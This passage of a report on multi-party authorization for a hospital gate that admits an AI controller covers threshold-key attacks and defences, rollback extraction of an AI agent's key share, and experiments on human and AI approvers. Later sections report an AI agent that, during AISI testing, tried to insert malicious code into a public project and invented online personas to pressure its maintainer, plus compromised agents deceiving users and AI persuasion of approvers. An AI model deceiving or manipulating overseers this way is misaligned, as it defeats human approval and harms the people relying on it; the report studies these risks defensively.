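A wrong number would leave its recipient with a useless share. To let recipients check their numbers, each sender publishes a commitment to each coefficient of its line, which is 2 raised to that coefficient, modulo 23. Approver 2's line is 1 + 4x, so the commitments are 2^1 = 2 and 2^4 = 16. Approver 3, at x = 3, receives the number 2 and checks that 2^2 equals 2 × 16^3 modulo 23. Both sides equal 4. If approver 2 had sent 6 instead, the left side would be 18, and approver 3 would object. Multiplying everyone's first commitment also gives the public key, since 16 × 2 × 4 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23, as before.

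This check is not enough when fewer than k approvers are honest, because the honest approvers then receive too few points to determine an attacker's polynomial. An approver who waits for everyone else to publish can pick a private key, then work backwards to commitments that make it the group's key. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, demonstrates this attack on election trustees, who jointly hold the key that decrypts votes. Under 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, the attack takes k dishonest approvers, who could sign anyway. Under 5-of-7 it takes three, and under 3-of-3 a single approver can end up knowing the entire key. Requiring all approvers to prove that they know the secret number behind their first commitment prevents the attack. FROST's usual key generation method includes this proof.

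### One participant who raises the threshold

In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a second flaw, which keeps the key secret but makes it unusable. Its *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* describes how one participant can raise the threshold unnoticed by using a curve where the others use straight lines.

Suppose approver 3 uses 2 + 8x + 3x² and publishes a third commitment for the extra term. The numbers approver 3 sends out still pass the check if the software accepts any number of commitments. But the group's line is now a parabola, so two shares are no longer enough. The shares become 2, 3 and 10. When approvers 1 and 3 combine theirs with the usual weights, they get 7 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 instead of 7, and the gate rejects their signature. With a cubic, even all three shares would not be enough. Approver 3, who knows the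 extra term, could still correct for it when signing, and would therefore have a secret veto as long as the coordinator checked only the finished signature.

To prevent this, the software has to count the commitments. Under a k-of-n rule, everyone should publish exactly k, and key generation should stop if anybody publishes more or fewer. Trail of Bits became curious about the problem while reviewing Chainflip's software, which already made this check, and then found ten other programs that didn't, including FROST's own reference implementation. The same trick during a change of members could destroy a key already in use, though Trail of Bits found no software vulnerable to that. The hospital can also test the key without reading any code, by having every possible pair of approvers sign a trial grant before the gate starts to trust the key.

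Failing to check other values can do more damage. In the theft from THORChain, a cryptocurrency network, a participant extracted other holders' shares by combining a malformed number that key generation had accepted with two flaws in the signing step.

The approvers also have to agree on whether key generation worked. In an example from Ruffing and Nick, a malicious member of a 2-of-3 group sends a bad number to one honest member and a good number to the other. The member with the bad number gives up, but the other believes key generation succeeded and starts to use the key. After that, nobody can sign without the malicious member. In Ruffing and Nick's protocol, ChillDKG, a key is ready only when all n members have signed the same record of the session. A member whose session hangs must keep the share, because somebody else may already have the full set of signatures.

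All this requires private channels between approvers who know whom they are talking to. If one IT administrator issues everyone's certificates, that administrator can impersonate any approver during setup. For the voting system Verificatum, the suggested procedure is that trustees bring their laptops to a meeting and compare fingerprints of their files. Benaloh and colleagues describe how three approvers around a table can share a key without polynomials. Each makes a key, and the group key is the sum of the three. Each then gives a copy of their own key to the person on their left, so any two people together hold all three keys. The basic key generation takes about a dozen lines of code, which an expert can read on the spot.

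### Where the shares sit

| Storage | Main strength | Main exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware security module | Resists copying, even by someone who has broken into the network | Anyone with the right login can make it sign; costly and complicated to run |
| Phone | The approver usually has it at hand | Malware, theft and automatic cloud backups |
| Paper in a safe | Out of reach of network attacks | Whoever opens the safe can photograph it; the approver must type it into a computer to use it |
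| Secure enclave | Keeps the share from other software on the same machine | Leaks through side channels; a restart wipes it unless somebody saves its state |

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation. Enclaves are cheaper and more flexible than hardware modules, but Benaloh and colleagues consider their physical protection weaker, given a long history of flaws involving side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as the timing of a calculation. With either device, an attacker who can't copy the share may still be able to use it in place, for example by pressing "approve" on the medical director's unlocked phone.

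Backups can give one person access to several shares. Suppose the hospital uses 3-of-5, and three approvers keep their shares on phones that back up to the hospital's cloud account. One cloud administrator can restore all three shares to a spare phone and sign a grant. This lowers the collusion threshold from three to one, although the list of approvers, the rule and the public key are unchanged. If the administrator can restore only two shares, they need one more approver, so the collusion threshold is two. The hospital should therefore count the shares each person can reach, including through backups, password resets and safes.

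Something similar happened in Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, when local citizens acted as trustees for an election. Benaloh and colleagues report that the citizens used devices with pre-installed software, and that the election administrator then kept the devices in safes. Each device needed a trustee's fingerprint, but the county also exported the keys to thumb drives in case a device broke, and stored the drives with the devices. This can happen without bad intentions, because the organiser and the technology supplier get most of the blame if a volunteer loses a key, which gives them a strong incentive to keep copies of everything. A hospital's IT department would feel the same pressure the first time someone lost a phone.

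Approvers can back up their shares without collecting them in one place. ChillDKG splits a backup into a secret seed, which the approver keeps, and a record of key generation, which contains shares only in encrypted form. The administrator can store that record for everyone and still be unable to sign, provided the seeds aren't in the same cloud account.

Ruffing and Nick also think it can be reasonable to have no backups and rely on k approvers keeping working shares. This is less risky for a 3-of-5 group than for the cryptologists' association with its 3-of-3 rule. According to Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares*, if enough approvers remain, they can also restore a colleague's lost share without rebuilding the key. They should first check who is asking, because a thief posing as the medical director with a broken phone could otherwise obtain a genuine share.

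### Refreshing the shares

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief who copies one share this year and another next year has enough shares to reconstruct the key. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed replacing the shares at regular intervals without changing the key.

In the worked signing example, the group's line is 7 + 3x. The approvers add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 6x, and get 7 + 9x. The height at x = 0 is still 7, so the public key is still 13 and the gate needs no change, but every share changes.

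| | Approver 1 | Approver 2 | Approver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old share, from 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Amount added, from 6x | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| New share, from 7 + 9x | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The 6 comes from combining random lines through zero, one from each approver, much as in key generation. The other approvers can check that each line passes through zero because its first commitment must be 2^0 = 1. With the new shares, approvers 1 and 3 get 7 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, the correct key. A thief with approver 1's old share and approver 3's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 75, which leaves a remainder of 9, the wrong key.

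Refreshing therefore forces a thief to collect k shares within one refresh period. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years, where a weekly refresh cuts the time available from five years to a week. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of copying any given share, independently of the others. Under 3-of-5 without refreshing, the chance that the thief has at least three shares after five years is 41%. With a monthly refresh, the chance that the thief copies at least three shares in the same month at some point in those five years is about 0.06%.

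Before a refresh, the approvers have to remove any intruders from their phones, since an intruder who still has access to a phone during the refresh gets the new share as well. They also need to renew the keys that secure their messages, or a thief who copied one can impersonate an approver and collect the next share. Refreshing doesn't help if somebody has already copied k shares in a single period, because that person can rebuild the key, and the hospital has to replace it.

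### When an approver leaves

A refresh keeps the same group of approvers. To change the group, the remaining approvers can reshare the key. Running key generation again would also work, but *Pivot* (2026) explains that it would produce a different public key. If twenty gates trusted the old key, each would then need to be updated.

Suppose approver 2 leaves before any refresh and approver 4 replaces them. Approvers 1 and 3 hold the shares 10 and 5, with weights 7 and 5. Their weighted shares are 70 and 25, which reduce to 4 and 3 modulo 11 and add up to the secret, 7. Neither approver reveals their number. Each uses it as the constant term of a new random line, say 4 + x and 3 + 5x, and sends each member of the new group the line's value at that member's number. Each member adds the two values they receive. The two lines sum to 7 + 6x, so the new shares of approvers 1, 3 and 4 are 2, 3 and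 9. By using parabolas instead of lines, they could move to a 3-of-5 rule at the same time.

If approver 1 started the line at 5 instead of 4, the new shares would be consistent with each other but belong to the wrong key. To prevent this, *Pivot*, which handles a different type of shared key, requires each old holder to prove that they reshared their true share. In the toy example, the check uses approver 1's public value, 12. Raising it to the 7th power leaves 16, which matches the commitment 2^4.

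Approver 2 still has the old share, though, and old shares still work with one another. If approver 1 kept the old 10, approvers 1 and 2 can combine 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, which leaves 7, and sign any grant they like. Blockchain Commons warns of this case, in which a removed member and one current member who failed to delete an old share can meet a 2-of-3 threshold. Approver 1 may have kept the old share without meaning to, because it could survive in last month's phone backup. Raising the threshold through resharing has the same weakness. If the hospital moves from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, any two old shares are still enough to sign a grant.

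When members hold shares of one key, the only reliable way to shut out a former member is to create a new key and have the gate stop accepting the old one. The hospital should probably do this whenever somebody leaves on bad terms. Removing a member is easier in groups that use separate keys, because an administrator can delete that person's public key from the gate's list. This is another reason for a hospital with its own gate to prefer separate keys.

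### An AI agent as a holder

A local AI agent and its key share are both stored as files, so whoever runs the computer can copy them without leaving any sign the agent could detect. If two of the three approvers in a 2-of-3 rule are agents on the same server, the server's administrator can approve any request alone.

The operator can also roll an agent back to an earlier state. Suppose the traffic agent has published its nonce commitments for a FROST signature. The operator saves a snapshot of the machine, asks the agent to sign a harmless request, restores the snapshot and asks it to sign a different one. The restored agent has no record of having used these nonces. Each response has three unknowns (two nonces and the share), so three responses are generally enough to work out the share without reading the agent's memory. Secure enclaves don't automatically prevent this, because an enclave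 whose state can be saved and restored can also be rolled back. Benaloh and colleagues warn that rollback could let someone use a key without the use appearing in the log.

An update from the vendor can change how every copy of the agent judges requests. The other approvers should treat a major update as a new approver and suspend the agent's key share until they have tested the new version. Running different software on each machine helps only partly. The Swiss Post voting system keeps four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one operating system would not necessarily expose all four keys, but the teams running the machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

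Attestation can settle some of these doubts. A chip signs a statement of which program it is running, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. In a design by Benaloh and colleagues, enclaves replace the human trustees. They attest to the published code they are running, the deletion of shares they no longer need, and the decryptions they have carried out. Auditors can check the whole record. If the hardware works as advertised, this is better evidence than a departing employee's promise that they shredded a paper copy.

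But attestation can't show that the agent judges well. The enclaves in that design decrypt whatever the administrator submits, and auditors look for anything improper afterwards, which would be too late for a hospital that has already let the controller in. Attestation that the traffic agent is running a particular model also doesn't show whether that model would accept a forged alert. If the agent sends its questions to a model in the vendor's data centre, attestation from the hospital's chip covers only the program that sends them. Identical attestations from three agents show only that all three run the same software.

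A workable rule is that no single host, vendor or administrator should be able to access k shares. Under 2-of-3, each vendor could therefore supply at most one agent that holds a share. Keeping an agent's share in a separate hardware module would stop anyone from copying the share along with the agent, though a compromised agent could still use the module to sign.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

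The best public record of people looking after a shared credential comes from the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. IANA manages this key under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

IANA stores its signing key whole in hardware modules at its facilities, and at least three of seven outside officers must be present to activate a module. These officers can't come from IANA's operator, its parent organisation ICANN, or Verisign, which runs the root zone's day-to-day signing key. Each officer holds the key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, and the box contains a card for the module. An officer can't use the card elsewhere, and the facility's staff aren't supposed to use it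 without the officer. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so security depends on the safes, the separate holders and the people watching.

IANA encrypts the backups with another key, which it splits among seven outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. These holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. If staff lose track of a backup even briefly while distributing a new key, they must treat the key as compromised and not use it. The hospital could easily adopt both the yearly check and the rule on lost backups.

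IANA usually holds a signing ceremony four times a year and publishes the scripts, camera footage and logs, most recently for *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026). IANA (2026) reported that the key's controls passed their sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception.

Physical safeguards can also lock out the people they are meant to serve. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that a fault had cut off access to one of the safes on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California. The repair began on the morning of the 14th. Late on the 15th, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported that the safe was open and the ceremony would start around midnight, 75 hours after the original time. Service continued without interruption because each ceremony prepares signatures well in advance, and IANA had a complete replica facility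 in Virginia as a fallback. A pharmacy waiting for the controller could not have waited 75 hours. IANA's policy requires only that the organisation be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice.

Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Domain Incite reported that four of them each mailed their safe deposit key in a tamper-evident bag to a different IANA employee, who stood in for them while they watched by video. Opening the boxes still took several people, but they all worked for IANA, so control was no longer split between organisations. The Register (2020) reported that this ceremony covered nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could be held. IANA could do this because it knew in advance what it would have to sign. A hospital that signed nine months of grants in advance would build up the kind of stockpile that thieves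 used against the exchange Drift.

Replacing the DNS root key is slow because computers around the world must be updated to trust the new one. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe the latest change as a multi-year process. IANA's parent, ICANN, switched to the new key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Some systems reportedly had problems despite the long preparation. A hospital with one gate could replace its key in an afternoon, so it has much less reason to keep trusting a key whose old shares it can't account for.

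## Experiments on human approvers

Even if the right people hold every key share, a second approver adds protection only by sometimes refusing a request the first would sign. The earlier calculations assumed that each approver signs a bad request 2% of the time, independently of the others. There seem to be no experiments on people deciding whether to give a supervising AI access, but researchers have tested pairs of people watching automated equipment, pairs of nurses checking drugs, and individuals approving the actions of AI agents. People in these experiments missed problems far more than 2% of the time, and a second person often helped less than the calculations predict.

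### Two people watching one machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. A computer aid prompted them to respond to gauges and map markers. It gave no prompt for six events that needed a response, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every fault by checking them. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

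Skitka also tested three remedies. Telling people that they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching people about the tendency to over-rely on such aids cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it didn't help them notice the events the aid had missed. Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version, reports the same pattern.

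Only the pilot in this experiment could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, so the pairs were not quite a quorum. An approver who has to sign may pay more attention than a co-pilot who only has to watch. But another experiment in the report suggests that some of the loss of attention happens before anyone is asked to sign. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. Hospital staff who count on the traffic agent to raise the alarm will probably look at the network less themselves.

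Having a partner can make people check less. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, participants who were told that a crewmate would be monitoring the same system cross-checked it significantly less than the other participants and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Psychologists call this social loafing. The effect was smaller in a group that also expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it to that person.

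That last result matters when choosing a signature scheme, because a threshold signature hides who signed and so lets approvers put in less effort without being noticed. A hospital that uses one should keep its own record of each approver's decisions and review them with that approver afterwards.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals already use a 2-of-2 rule by requiring two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, tested the practice in simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors in sets of medication. Each pair of nurses worked through some sets with one nurse checking and others with both checking separately, in random order.

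One nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89%, so the second nurse added roughly half of the possible gain. Loafing can explain part of the shortfall, and some errors may also have been hard for everyone to see.

Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs. Among those with at least five years in the job, the detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among early-career nurses, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Their rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, which suggests they made less effort when someone else would check after them. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding a junior manager to its list of approvers will help much.

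The researchers in the trial had nurses check independently, which nurses rarely do on real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, reports observational data from a children's hospital where 3,563 doses needed a double-check. Nurses carried out more than 90% of these checks, but only 36, about 1%, were fully independent. Most of the others were "primed" checks, in which the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, for example by naming the drug. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one.

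*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes primed checking as a way for nurses to meet the two-signature requirement when people and time were short. Repetition also made the second check feel pointless. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". If the hospital admits the controller every week for routine repairs, approvers could easily assume that a forged request in the tenth week is as valid as the earlier ones.

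The wider evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed thirteen studies, ten of them observational, and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, argued against abandoning the practice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which defends the selective use of independent checks.

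The results among doctors are more encouraging. Bloom, Guinemer and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of systematic cross-checking between emergency physicians, with 1,680 patients in six departments. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports that cross-checking reduced medical errors. It also notes that one doctor usually manages an emergency patient alone and decides quickly on incomplete information. The first person to judge the ransomware alert would be in much the same position, so a second opinion could help more there than on a routine drug round.

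The nursing data also count against Schrock's advice that, for the most valuable actions, approvers should see earlier decisions before they sign, because those decisions would prime every approver after the first. The hospital can show all approvers the same evidence but hide their decisions until everyone has decided.

### Approving one request after another

People soon learn to click through familiar prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people almost automatically accepted consent dialogs that looked like boilerplate. AI agents have brought the problem back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, two companies that make agents, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose.

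Some users avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A gate should therefore never skip an approval request because the user approved earlier ones.

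An experiment from August 2026 complicates the case for asking people for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to rule on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

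Another group first set standing rules for spending, publishing, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Counting the actions their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60.4% of all overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

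It isn't clear why this group approved more, but having written the rules, they may have felt that the hard thinking was done. Yan cautions that the groups differed in several ways, and that rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. The experiment still shows that cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee more careful answers. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, which supports forbidding some actions outright, as the hospital does with changes to the gate.

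What approvers see seems to matter more. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55.0% of forbidden requests when shown a short description and 24.2% when shown the fullest display. Showing the exact details of the command lowered the rate to 43.3%. The share of comprehension questions answered correctly rose from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the fullest display. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people shown a full log approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests, with or without an added statement of the combined effect.

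Approvers can also do a lot of checking and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot. According to Hossain and colleagues, the display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

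### When the agent itself is lying

The case closest to the hospital's is an approver who relies on a compromised local agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs, and secretly turned the agent against them. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The hospital's head of security might not do better, since technical experts were often more susceptible because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

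Ordinary security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the task and make checking easy. For example, a screen could refuse an approver's signature until the approver has opened the live view of the pharmacy server.

The table applies these error rates to a quorum, assuming that approvers err independently and that people who didn't notice the lying agent would have signed.

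| Situation | One approver signs a bad request | 2-of-3 admits | 3-of-5 admits | 3-of-3 admits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full log and statement of combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 15% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Asked about every action (Yan) | 40.3% | 36% | 32% | 6.5% |
| Short description only (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 57% | 59% | 17% |
| Compromised agent (Li and colleagues) | 91.4% | 98% | 99.4% | 76% |

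If each approver is more likely than not to sign a bad request, a 3-of-5 rule does worse than a single approver, because majority voting amplifies its members' tendencies. Requiring all five to agree still reduces wrongful admissions, but then one sleeping approver blocks genuine requests. Here, better evidence reduces wrongful admissions much more than extra approvers do. Replacing a short description with the fullest display cuts them from 59% to 10% under 3-of-5, whereas going from one approver to 3-of-5 with the short description makes them slightly more common.

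These rates may not carry over to a hospital. The participants had little at stake, and trained approvers who fear for their patients may check requests more carefully. On the other hand, half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were bad, so participants had frequent practice at refusing. An approver who has seen only genuine requests for a year may be less alert.

### An AI that argues its case

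A controller that can talk to approvers adds another source of error. Two large experiments from 2025 measured how well AI changes people's minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political question with either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those details, it had no clear advantage.

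In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

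In these experiments, people shifted their opinions on a political question, with nothing to lose and nothing to inspect. An approver's opinion can shift without producing a signature, since someone whose willingness to admit the controller rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 will still refuse if they need to reach 80 to sign. An approver can also walk to the pharmacy and check what they have been told. The finding about accuracy makes checking more valuable, because a persuasive case built on many factual claims gives the approver plenty to verify.

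The experiments understate the danger in other ways. They report averages, but a controller can wait for a night when two approvers are already at 75 out of 100, and it can try again after a refusal. Models have also improved a lot since 2025. And people who are still doubtful at the end of a call sometimes sign anyway, because they are tired or don't want to hold up a colleague.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case outside the laboratory in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real public software project while AISI was testing AI models' hacking skills. The agent invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it can't yet say whether the agent understood that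 it was dealing with real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm, and only narrowly.

Fake colleagues like these could mislead a quorum. If three people tell an approver that the pharmacy needs the controller, the controller may be posing as all three. The gate counts only enrolled keys, so it can reject an invented approver, but it can't stop the controller from phoning the real approvers while posing as a pharmacist.

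The debate experiments tested persuading one person at a time, and persuading a quorum is also different. If the controller approaches approvers separately, it can use the first signature as an argument for the second. If they meet, one sceptic can warn the rest, or the most senior approver can silence the sceptic. If each approver records a verdict before they meet, any doubt is at least on record, and an approver who reverses a verdict has to do so openly.

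### Procedures for the hospital

Some of the procedures these experiments point to have been tried on people, though never for admitting an AI.

| Procedure | Tested on people? | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvers record a verdict before seeing anyone else's | Yes, with nurses in simulations | Whether staff keep it up once the researchers leave |
| The hospital tracks each approver and gives feedback | Yes, in a simulated monitoring task | Whether it works for decisions made a few times a year |
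| Approvers train on over-reliance | Yes, with students in a flight simulator | It did not help with events the aid missed |
| The screen shows the full log and the combined effect | Yes, with volunteers judging an office agent | How much the statement of combined effect adds to the log |
| The gate sends fewer requests | Partly, and approvals went up | Whether the standing rules caused the rise |
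| Each approver checks a different source | No; He and Yu simulated it for AI reviewers | Whether people stick to their own source |
| The controller has no contact with approvers until their verdicts are in | No | Whether anyone can enforce it during an emergency |
| Approvers can take their time, and silence counts as refusal | No | How many genuine requests would lapse |

The gate should never treat inaction as consent, because a tired approver at 02:00 would let a request through by doing nothing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant oversaw a playback of an AI agent doing eight tasks on manipulative websites, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. Hossain and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of oversight helps people avoid manipulation but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

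For the pharmacy, the gate could page all the approvers at once and assign each a different source to check. The head of security would read the network log, the medical director would call the ward, and a pharmacist would go downstairs to look at the server. Each would enter a verdict and a reason without seeing the others'. If they disagreed, they would then talk while the controller remained disconnected.

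Independent double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medication in the nurses' trial, whereas the exponential model gives an average of 50 minutes for two out of three approvers to reply at all. Most of the delay comes from waking people up, so the hospital saves little time by rushing them once they are awake.

The hospital could also measure its own approvers by occasionally sending them forged requests as drills, with the gate set to ignore the result. After a few dozen drills, it would have a rough error rate for the group to replace the invented 2% in the threshold calculation. It would also see whether the same forgeries fool everyone. Drills would add to the number of requests, so they should be rare, and staff should know that they happen.

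## Experiments on AI approvers

A hospital has good reason to want several AI agents on its list of approvers, because they are available at 02:00 and can read a long network log in seconds. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda by the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, advises against relying on AI agents to check one another. Multi-party authorization depends on approvers having different context and largely uncorrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data may lack both, because they are likely to share blind spots and be fooled by the same inputs. The agenda prefers human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software obeys a rule.

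The agenda gives no measurements to support this, and several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services or agent-monitoring tools. But experiments published in 2026 mostly support it and also show which combinations of approvers do better.

### How often AI judges are wrong together

In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on some tests, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Kohli (2026) cites this result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and measures how shared errors affect a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of approvers, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right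 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Using models from different developers barely helped. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six independent people, though the comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave.

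Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested models on a task closer to an approver's job. Three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, read the same documents and decided whether 1,189 events had happened. Each was right about 82% of the time. The correlations between their errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent approvers. All three were wrong on 114 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced about seven. Requiring three matching answers therefore cut the error rate from 18% to 10%, compared with 0.6% if the errors had been independent.

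Some of these shared errors came from the documents. When asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, all three models wrongly answered no because none of the ten documents mentioned it. Giving each model its own documents might have prevented that error. It would probably not have helped with a question about whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme. The documents implied cuts of about $825 billion but didn't confirm that the bill had become law, so all three models answered no.

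Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning before they gave a final answer. The group was then right 76% of the time, compared with 83% when the models didn't confer. Kota's explanation is that some models used confident but wrong arguments to talk others out of correct answers. The counts don't support that explanation. Only 88 individual answers changed, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so the models must already have been less accurate before they conferred, perhaps because their instructions differed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against letting AI approvers confer.

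### When the AI approvers agree

When Kota's three models split, the majority was right only 58% of the time, compared with 88% when they were unanimous. A split vote is therefore a good reason to wake a person. But waking someone only when the AI approvers split would miss the errors in unanimous votes, which were wrong 12% of the time.

In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that this would miss errors on which the classifiers agree. They tested two classifiers of an older type, not language models, on 82,332 records of network traffic, which is roughly what the hospital's traffic agent monitors. Both classifiers were wrong on 13.4% of the records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been unrelated. When the two disagreed, the system adopted the more serious verdict, which removed most of the misses in those cases. The system still underrated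 1,793 cases, and the classifiers had agreed in 90.6% of them.

A more accurate classifier can increase the share of underrated cases. A larger version of one classifier was slightly more accurate but disagreed with the other less often, and that share rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. McDonnell and colleagues found smaller changes in the same direction in hospital readmission data.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that a nonexistent software vulnerability was real. The review method it proposes therefore ends with a mandatory practical test. For the hospital, the test could be as simple as trying to open a file on the pharmacy server.

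### A valid approval of a false claim

The gate cannot protect against approvers who agree on a false claim. In the single-model check by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick worked on 80 tasks under rules that required one signer, two named signers or any two of three. False claims never led to the protected action when the attacker had compromised too few signers to meet the rule, and always did when the attacker had compromised enough. As the authority cut predicts, the signer threshold determined whether anyone could build a valid proof, but the tool that checked the proof could not verify that the claim was true. Llama was the only model to pass the study's entry checks, which tested both behaviour and output format.

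The study also tested how AI agents react to signs of authority. Two models became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim when they saw that an authenticated party had delegated authority to the claim's source. They also became more likely to act on true claims, by similar amounts. The models had no evidence to distinguish true claims from false ones, so the experiment measured only how much they trusted the credential. A later test that showed only the source's identity did not reproduce the effect.

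An AI approver that sees the medical director's signature might likewise sign more readily, whether or not the ransomware is real. This is another reason to hide earlier decisions until everyone has decided. AI agents can also be too reluctant. Under a 2-of-3 rule, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for the protected action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

### Counting sources on payments

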